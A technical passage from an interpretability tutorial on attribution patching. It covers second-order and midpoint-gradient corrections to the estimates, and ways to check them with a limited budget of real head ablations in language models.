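The method's settings also affected which circuits it found. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of gradient method, averaging and replacement values. Some circuits had a similarity index of only 0.07 to 0.09 with the most typical circuit for the task, even though their error rates were nearly the same. Similar faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that two methods have found the same heads.

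Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the estimates. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on individual examples, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For estimates from ordinary edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They did not repeat this comparison with EAP-IG, so it is unclear whether averaging gradients along a path makes the scores steadier across examples.

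## Measuring and correcting the error with second derivatives

Attribution patching can be nearly exact in one model and almost useless in another. In the robot-control model π0.5, for example, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found a correlation of only 0.097 between estimated and measured effects, even after excluding changes to directions, for which the estimate had the wrong sign. Such failures can't be detected from the gradient alone, because it contains no information about how the slope changes between the original and patched activations. Zhang and Wang therefore use second derivatives to assess the likely error in each estimate and then correct it.

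### The quadratic term and the remainder

Let $f(t) = M(a + t\delta)$ again be the metric as a head's output moves from $a$ to its replacement. The second derivative of this curve is $f''(t) = \delta^\top H(a + t\delta)\,\delta$, and Taylor's theorem in its integral form gives

$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,f''(t)\,dt.$$

Splitting $f''(t)$ into its starting value and its change since the start gives the error of the first-order estimate:

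$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\big[f''(t) - f''(0)\big]\,dt.$$

The integral is the remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ from the opening section. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance, the bracket is at most $L_3\, t\,\|\delta\|^3$. Since $\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{6}$, the remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. Halving the displacement therefore divides the quadratic term by 4 and the bound on the remainder by 8.

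Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the Hessian at three points along each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2 small, the median $L_3$ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if curvature builds up over the layers that a head's output passes through.

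### A reliability score from one more backward pass

The quadratic term does not require the full Hessian. After the first backward pass has produced the gradient $g$, the program computes the single number $g \cdot \delta$ and differentiates it again with respect to the head's output. Because $\delta$ is constant, the result is

$$\nabla_a (g \cdot \delta) = H\delta,$$

which is called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). Its dot product with $\delta$ gives $\delta^\top H\delta$. The corrected estimate and the reliability score are

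$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{HVP}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta, \qquad \tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

The quadratic term hardly matters when the score is near 0. When the score is near 1, the term is as large as the estimate and can double or cancel it.

In the earlier logistic loss example, removing a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1 and raises the loss by 0.265, while the first-order estimate of the rise is 0.095. The second derivative of the loss at 3 is 0.045, so the quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.045 \times 2^2 = 0.090$. Adding it to the first-order estimate gives 0.185, and the reliability score is 0.95. The score correctly indicates a large error but is too low, because the actual error is 1.8 times the first-order estimate.

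### Correcting in several steps

When the displacement is long, the curvature at the start says little about the rest of the path. Zhang and Wang then divide the displacement into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and a new HVP at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

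Each step leaves a remainder of at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^3)$. The $K$ remainders sum to at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps divides the bound by 4. In the logistic example, two steps add 0.070 and 0.172, for a total of 0.242. Five steps give a total of 0.261.

Taking several steps is especially important when attention is saturated. In the earlier two-key example, the attention weight falls by 0.498, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015. One second-order step raises the estimate to just 0.059, while five steps raise it to 0.488. The reliability score of 3.0 is a clear warning, so second derivatives can detect an error that they cannot correct in a single step.

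### Separate heads and joint products

An ordinary backward pass gives the gradients of all heads at once, but a single HVP does not give all their quadratic terms. If the displacements of all heads enter the product together, the part that belongs to head $h$ is

$$\sum_k \delta_h^\top H_{hk}\,\delta_k,$$

which includes a cross term for every other head. In the OR gate, whose cross term is −1, the joint product gives each head a correction of −½. This is the head's share of the effect of removing both, not the effect of removing it alone.

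Zhang and Wang describe taking each head's correction from such a joint product, which is how they get to two backward passes per prompt. The cross terms are too large to ignore. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues compared their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) with each head's own curvature. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152. Giving the displacements random signs makes the cross terms average out over many products, but at a ratio of 77, it would take about 6,000 products to reduce the noise to the size of the head's own curvature. Computing a separate product for each head would give every head's curvature exactly with only 1,152 products.

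Computing a separate Hessian-vector product (HVP) for each head takes more computation than real patching, which needs only one forward pass per head. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per HVP and 0.009 seconds per patch, so one HVP took as long as about 15 patches. Part of the gap arose because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the HVPs one at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, the five-step correction took 169 seconds for 256 neurons of a layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in that layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

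The same comparison weakens Zhang and Wang's argument against integrated gradients in large models. They call the method infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because ten steps for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. But 1,024 forward passes, one per head, would measure every head's effect exactly.

They also propose a workflow that computes the reliability score for all components and corrects only those above a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the score is the size of the correction, so computing the score already gives the one-step correction. Selecting heads this way saves computation only if the next step is a multi-step correction or a real patch.

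### Results on fourteen combinations of model and task

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The metric was the log probability of the right next token. For IOI, the corrupted prompts swapped the names. For factual recall and Greater-Than, they replaced the token at one position with a random one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

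| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, the displacements were so long that a single quadratic correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Three or more steps prevented this.

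First-order estimates for a typical head were much better than the table suggests. The median error over all heads was 4% to 7% of the true effect in four models, and one second-order step reduced it to about 1%. The correction also worked for zero ablation, the relevant intervention for pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it reduced the median error from 13.2% to 2.2% when head outputs were replaced with zeros, and from 4.9% to 0.9% when they were replaced with outputs from another prompt. The larger initial error with zeros fits the earlier argument that longer displacements make linear estimates less accurate.

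The errors that remain on factual recall are harder to explain. Integrated gradients computed separately for each head should converge to the exact effect, but with 10 steps they still had an error of 40.6% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. If curvature between the sampled points caused this error, 35 steps should have removed most of it. A mismatch between the estimated and measured interventions, or a very abrupt change along the path, could produce an error that more steps do not reduce.

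With ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were about equally accurate. The differences were not significant on seven of the nine smaller combinations, and the five-step correction was slightly better on the other two.

### Rankings and the case of L4H11

Zhang and Wang also compared the estimated and true rankings of heads using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation ranged from 0.35 on IOI in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, so between 68% and 86% of pairs were in the right order. Factual recall in Gemma-2-2B had the best ranking despite having one of the larger errors in the table. One second-order step changed these correlations by at most 0.015.

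The correction mattered more for some of the top heads. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect as 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, above the recommended threshold of 0.3. Its higher rank helped increase the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. On Greater-Than in the same model, five steps increased the overlap for the top five heads from 70% to 83%.

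More accurate scores for single edges also improved circuits on the MIB benchmark. The five-step scores, computed separately for each edge, did better than edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six combinations. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, CPR rose from 0.86 with edge attribution patching to 1.33 with the five-step scores, still well below GIM's 2.47.

### How well the score detects bad estimates

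Zhang and Wang tested how well the reliability score identifies estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a 70% probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, and about 3% of those below the threshold. The score is therefore more reliable for ruling out bad estimates than for identifying them.

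Most of its mistakes involved small displacements or small effects. When Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by either quantity, the AUC was above 0.97 in all but the lowest quarter, in every model they tested this way. A relative error of 50% usually matters little for a head with almost no effect. A researcher knows the size of the displacement in advance, but not that of the true effect.

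### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang's claim that most of the error arises downstream must be true for a head's output. The output is added to the residual stream, and addition has no curvature, so all the curvature must arise later. But the downstream network includes the softmaxes of later heads, so a saturated name mover could be why an earlier head such as L4H11 gets too low a score, although the experiments do not identify the cause for L4H11.

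Their evidence from MLP neurons against local curvature has a gap. Let $z$ be the input of a neuron, $\phi$ its activation function and $D$ the metric as a function of the neuron's output. Differentiating $M(z) = D(\phi(z))$ twice gives

$$M''(z) = D''(\phi(z))\,\phi'(z)^2 + D'(\phi(z))\,\phi''(z).$$

The first term is the downstream curvature. The second is the local curvature multiplied by how strongly the metric responds to the neuron. Zhang and Wang compare $M''$ with $\phi''$ alone. They also try $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi''(z)\,\delta^2$ as a correction and get an error of over 750%. This correction omits the factor $D'$ and so has the wrong units, which means its failure does not show that the local term is small.

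Another of their measurements suggests that the local term is large. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches to neuron inputs and 6.2% for patches to neuron outputs. In Pythia-410M, the errors were 35.2% and 4.3%. The two interventions have the same true effect, because the activation function turns the replacement input into the replacement output. The extra error must therefore come from approximating the activation function by its tangent.

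Queries and keys feed into a softmax, much as a neuron's inputs feed into its activation function. The correction by Kramár and colleagues can therefore remove a large error in the estimates for queries and keys, even if downstream curvature is the main source of error for head outputs.

In a comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang included their own version of AtP\*. It reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while one second-order step reduced it to 1.0%. They describe their version as approximating the softmax linearly, whereas the original recomputes it, so the comparison does not directly test the original's saturation correction.

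### Gradients at the midpoint

A gradient taken halfway between the original and replacement outputs removes the quadratic error without any second derivatives. Expanding the curve around $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives

$$f(1) = f(\tfrac12) + \tfrac12 f'(\tfrac12) + \tfrac18 f''(\tfrac12) + \tfrac1{48} f'''(\tfrac12) + \dots$$

$$f(0) = f(\tfrac12) - \tfrac12 f'(\tfrac12) + \tfrac18 f''(\tfrac12) - \tfrac1{48} f'''(\tfrac12) + \dots$$

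Both ends are equally far from the middle, so the terms with $f''$ are identical and disappear when we subtract:

$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(\tfrac12) + \tfrac1{24} f'''(\tfrac12) + \dots$$

Under the same assumption about the Hessian as before, the error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/24$, a quarter of the bound for one second-order step. The logistic example shows the difference:

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated rise in loss | Error |
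|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 1 | 0.095 | −0.170 |
| One second-order step | 2 | 0.185 | −0.079 |
| Two second-order steps | 4 | 0.242 | −0.023 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1 | 0.238 | −0.026 |
| Gradients at the midpoints of four equal steps | 4 | 0.263 | −0.002 |

The method in the last row is a form of integrated gradients. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) makes this change to EAP-IG, evaluating each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end. With $T$ steps, the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$, with no extra computation. For the same number of backward passes, midpoint gradients have a worst-case error bound one-sixteenth that of the multi-step HVP.

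*Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) tested midpoint gradients on patches that replace the entire residual stream at one position, using the logit difference as the metric. Just before the output, each model's median error for the average estimate was between 0.05% and 3.8% of the measured effect, across 13 models. The paper left a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, out of this check because that model caps its logits. This is a large improvement on Nanda's results for the residual stream, where ordinary attribution patching did badly.

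The paper also tested whether the remaining errors follow the theory. Many of its test sets contain every prompt pair in both directions. Averaging ordinary first-order estimates over the two directions is equivalent to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path. The error of this average should be about twice that of the midpoint estimate and have the opposite sign. In the logistic example, the two-ended average is 0.316, an error of +0.052 against −0.026 for the midpoint. Just before the output, the errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases in which both were nonzero, and the median ratio of midpoint error to two-ended error was −0.52. Because of this pattern, a weighted average that gives the midpoint estimate twice the weight of the two-ended average cancels most of the remaining error. In the logistic example, it gives 0.264, compared with the true value of 0.265.

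In earlier layers of six small models, the midpoint estimate was typically 1% to 3% larger than the measured effect. It was closer to that effect than the ordinary estimate was at 79% to 86% of the layers and positions tested, depending on the model.

These tests replaced the whole residual stream, so they needed only one midpoint for the entire patch. Each attention head needs its own midpoint, because moving all heads halfway at once would divide their joint effect among them, as AttAttr's layer path does. Estimating a single head's effect requires running the model with only that head's output at the midpoint and then running a backward pass, which takes more computation than measuring the effect exactly.

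## Checking the estimates with a limited number of real ablations

An ablation gives a head's exact effect, so a researcher who can ablate every head does not need estimates. At the 0.009 seconds per patch that Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, patching 1,024 heads takes about 9 seconds on one short prompt and about two and a half hours on 1,000. Larger models, longer prompts or separate scores for each position take much longer. When there isn't time to ablate every head, the researcher has to choose which ones to ablate.

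### Largest estimates first

The usual approach, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, is to ablate heads in order of the absolute value of their estimated effect. This exposes false positives immediately but misses false negatives that rank below the point where the ablations stop. For example, checking only the top 20 heads of GPT-2 small on IOI would miss L4H11, which ranks 27th by attribution patching but 7th by true effect.

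One can instead use Zhang and Wang's reliability score to find heads with doubtful estimates, but in a large model, computing the score for a head takes longer than ablating that head.

### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the number of forward passes needed to verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the compute spent on the estimates. With a perfect ranking, verification would take only $K$ passes. In the GPT-2 example, verifying the top seven heads takes at least 27 ablations, plus the equivalent of four passes for the estimates.

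The experiments covered four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The attention components were the query, key, value and output of every head at every position. Some experiments used a single prompt pair: an IOI pair, the pair about Barcelona and Beijing, or two unrelated pieces of text. Others averaged over 120 IOI pairs or over 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an".

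Attribution patching competed with four methods that use only real patches:

- **Iterative** patches components one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, it can use early results to decide which components to verify first.
- **Blocks** patches fixed groups of components, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- **Hierarchical** does the same with groups inside larger groups. If only one of 1,024 heads had any effect, splitting the candidates into three at each level would find it in about 20 runs.
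- **Subsampling** patches many random subsets and compares the runs that include a component with those that do not.

Attribution patching was clearly better than all four alternatives, though grouping and subsampling did beat patching in random order. Correcting for saturation and cancellation improved attribution patching further. Its lead shrank only a little on the unrelated texts, so the lead does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. The remaining false negatives mattered much less when the target was 90% of the top components instead of all of them, because they were a small minority.

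Ablating heads in blocks can hide important ones on tasks like IOI. If a block contains both a name mover and a negative name mover, their effects can cancel and make the block look unimportant. Subsampling avoids this by assigning the heads to different subsets on different runs.

These results concern the ranking of the components. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. They suggest ordinary patching for entire layers, where the linear estimate is less trustworthy and there are fewer components to test.

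### An upper limit on missed effects

Random subsets are also useful after verification, because they can test all the unverified heads at once. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each head $h$, let $\bar\Delta_h^+$ be the average effect of the subsets that include it and $\bar\Delta_h^-$ the average for those that do not. If effects add up, the difference between these averages estimates the effect of $h$ alone. Its standard error is

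$$s_h = \sqrt{\frac{(s_h^+)^2}{m_h^+} + \frac{(s_h^-)^2}{m_h^-}},$$

where $s_h^\pm$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs and $m_h^\pm$ are the numbers of runs. The upper limit for all unverified heads is

$$U = \max_h \Big( \big|\bar\Delta_h^+ - \bar\Delta_h^-\big| + t\,s_h \Big),$$

with $t$ taken from Welch's t-test, which allows the two standard deviations to differ. For 95% confidence and many runs, $t$ is about 1.65.

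The limit needs no correction for testing many heads. It can be wrong only if some head's effect is above $U$, and the test for that head would miss such an effect at most 5% of the time.

In one test, the limit came close to the largest real miss fairly early. In another, which had no large miss, the limit kept falling with more runs. With a collection of prompt pairs, each run can use a different randomly chosen pair, so the method takes far less compute than verifying a thousand components on every pair. The limit then applies to a head's average effect, so the method can still miss a head that matters for only one name in the IOI prompts.

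### When effects do not add up

The comparison of subsets assumes that the effect of patching several heads together is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose instead that each pair of heads $h$ and $k$ adds an interaction $\sigma_{hk}$ whenever a subset contains both. If every head enters a subset with probability $p$, Kramár and colleagues show that the expected difference for head $h$ is

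$$\Delta_h + p\sum_{k \ne h}\sigma_{hk}.$$

In the OR gate, $\Delta_h = 0$ and $\sigma = -1$, so the expected difference is $-p$. With $p = 0.01$, the difference is only −0.01, so the redundancy is hard to detect. With $p = 0.5$, each head appears to have an effect of −0.5. That value is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removing one head, but it is useful to someone planning to remove many.

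Kramár and colleagues used 1% or 3% and found that larger values consistently did worse. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead ablates 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs per example. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which heads are intact, much as *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) does for components of many kinds of model. Each coefficient describes what a head contributes when most of the other heads are ablated. Testing the regression on held-out runs shows how close to additive the heads' effects are at that level of ablation.

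On IOI in GPT-2 small, adding up the effects of single heads can badly underestimate the effect of removing them together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the three main name movers changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 separate effects. Even exact ablations of single heads do not reliably identify the backups. Ranking heads by measured effect placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 65% for attribution patching and 50% for chance.

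The paper solves this by measuring each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This raised the figure to 94%. A gradient-based version did almost as well, so a researcher can look for backup heads by removing the top heads, recomputing the estimates and checking which have grown.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a larger gap in tiny models with 16 heads, trained to sort numbers. Removing components with high gradients but little individual effect lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points when they were removed one at a time, and by 43.8 points when they were removed together. Ye calls this 14 times the predicted damage, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average drop for one component, rather than by the sum of the individual drops. For a set of two components,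 the joint drop would be about 7 times that sum.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites measurements in which interactions on IOI grew in proportion to the distance between the original and patched activations. A zero baseline usually moves a head's output further than a matched prompt does, so it may make additivity less reliable.

### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Each real ablation also reveals the error of one estimate. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses these errors to correct components it has not measured. On a single prompt, the method works as follows:

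1. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal bands.
2. Measure a random sample with the same number from each band, and subtract each estimate from its measured effect to get the error.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on the largest remaining estimates.
4. Add the median error of the sample to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

Using the median keeps one extreme error from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, their median is 0.02, but their mean is 0.116, which would shift the estimate for a typical component far too much.

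Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements per layer, 64 of them for the sample. Compared with using the same running time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

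On a subset of the Gemma prompts, ordinary attribution patching had a total error of only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7% to 1.2%. Verification alone helped little on factual completion because the error was spread over thousands of neurons.

The random sample is essential. Zhang and colleagues also tried shifting the estimates for components that had not been ablated by the median error found from ablating the components with the largest estimates, which requires no separate sample. This increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The errors for components with large estimates tend to be too large, or of the wrong sign, to correct the other estimates.

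Sampling reduces the number of large estimates the researcher can verify, so it helps only when the unmeasured errors mostly have the same sign and similar sizes. The experiments do not show that this holds for attention heads on a single prompt. A layer has far fewer heads than neurons, and if a few heads cause most of the error, shifting every estimate by the same amount will not correct it.

### Errors that recur across prompts

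For heads, Zhang and colleagues tested a different correction. If attribution patching makes similar errors for a head across prompts, measurements on earlier prompts can correct its average estimated effect on later ones. They measured the effects of the 32 heads with the largest estimates on each of 50 calibration prompts, for a total of 1,600 measurements. They then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts and left the estimates for unmeasured heads unchanged.

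On factual completion, this correction lowered the error in average head effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B compared with uncorrected attribution patching, even though the measurements covered at most 18% of the heads. Across all the tasks, using the 1,600 measured effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates.

However, the correction raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with selection bias, because a head's error enters the calibration data only when its estimate is large. Suppose a head's error is +0.4 on the one prompt in ten where its estimate is large and −0.05 on the others. Its average error is −0.005, but the calibration data contain only the +0.4. Adding 0.4 to the average estimate would make the estimate much less accurate. A correction helps only if it has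 the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would avoid the bias.

Guided-AP can also learn which heads to verify on later prompts. This worked on some tasks but not others, and at the smallest budget the projected break-even points ranged from 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. In an analysis of 100 prompts, verifying more heads was always better. Where correcting average effects helped, it broke even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

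### A plan for 1,024 heads and 100 ablations

Suppose a researcher can afford 100 ablations, each averaged over the same 50 prompts. This plan combines the methods above:

| Ablations | What to ablate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The heads with the largest estimates, one at a time | Confirm the important heads |
| 20 | A random sample of the other 984, five from each quarter of the ranking | Measure typical errors |
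| 36 | The remaining 964, in 12 random groups of about 80, divided three different ways | Limit the size of missed effects |
| 2 | Two pairs of these groups, each pair together | Test additivity |
| 2 | Individual heads that the groups make suspicious | Find a missed head |

The logit difference is the best metric for checking the estimates if the task has two clear answers, because it avoids the interactions that the loss creates.

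The 20 sampled heads are too few to rule out rare misses. If none of them has a large effect, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of the unverified heads do, which could still be more than 130 heads. Each remaining head appears in exactly 3 of the 36 group ablations, so the researcher compares those 3 results with the other 33. Three runs are too few to estimate a separate standard deviation for each head, but if the effects are additive, one standard deviation pooled across all the runs is enough.

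Suppose the strongest head has an effect of 1 and the 964 heads have effects of about 0.01 in random directions. The total effect of a group has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the comparison for each head has a standard error of about 0.05. Among this many heads, the largest difference due to chance is about three standard errors, and the confidence limit adds almost two more. The plan can therefore rule out a missed effect above roughly 0.25, but not one of 0.1. Halving this limit would take about four times as many group ablations.

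Subtracting the sum of the gradient estimates from each group's measured effect can reduce the noise. The comparison then puts a bound on the error in each head's estimate, rather than on the head's effect.

A missed head with a large effect should shift all three of its groups by a similar amount. There are 1,728 possible combinations of three groups, so a head shares its combination with fewer than one other head on average. Two individual ablations are therefore often enough to identify the missed head.

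If effects are additive, the 12 group effects should have the same total in all three divisions, and ablating two groups together should give the sum of their separate effects. If either test clearly fails, the confidence limit is not valid.

The 20 sampled errors also show whether it is worth trying to shift all the estimates by the same amount. If at least 15 errors have the same sign, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The researcher can then shift each sampled estimate by the median error of the other 19 and keep the correction only if the average error falls. Learning each head's recurring error would take far more than 100 ablations.

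Finally, the researcher should ablate the most important verified heads together and recompute the gradients to look for backup heads.

### What to report

A list of important heads is hard to interpret without the baseline, the metric, the prompts and the direction of patching. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a reason to state the baseline exactly. If a component outputs 4 on true statements and 6 on false ones, always setting its output to 5 removes the distinction. Zero is on the same side of 5 as 4 is, but five times as far away, so zeroing the component exaggerates the signal for "true" instead of removing it.

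The report should also give the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects. The 20 sampled heads are better for this than the top 40, whose estimates cover only part of the range. A correlation from 20 heads is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.2. Results from another model or training run are a poor substitute. Ye scored components by the size of their weight gradients, which is a different method from attribution patching. The average correlation between these scores and measured importance was 0.72 for reversing sequences and 0.27 for sorting them. Across ten training runs on sorting, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

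The heads with the largest estimation errors are worth listing separately, with each head's estimated effect, measured effect and rank. The average error can be small even when the estimates place one of the most important heads near the bottom of the ranking.

### When to abandon the estimates

Some results mean that the researcher should stop relying on the ranking:

- **Many of the top 40 estimates have the wrong sign or are several times too large.** The cause may be a bug or a mismatched baseline, which a much smaller displacement can help to distinguish from curvature.
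- **Measured effects do not decline down the list.** If heads 31 to 40 matter as much as the first ten, equally important heads probably lie beyond the 40th.
- **A sampled head has an effect as large as those of the verified heads.** One such head in 20 suggests about 50 among the 984, although the true number could be much smaller.

It would then be better to use the same compute to ablate every head on fewer prompts. The plan's ablations use 5,000 forward passes, which is almost enough to measure all 1,024 heads exactly on five prompts. If the ranking looks sound but additivity fails, the individual scores may still be useful, but an engineer who wants to remove a set of heads has to test the effect of ablating them together.
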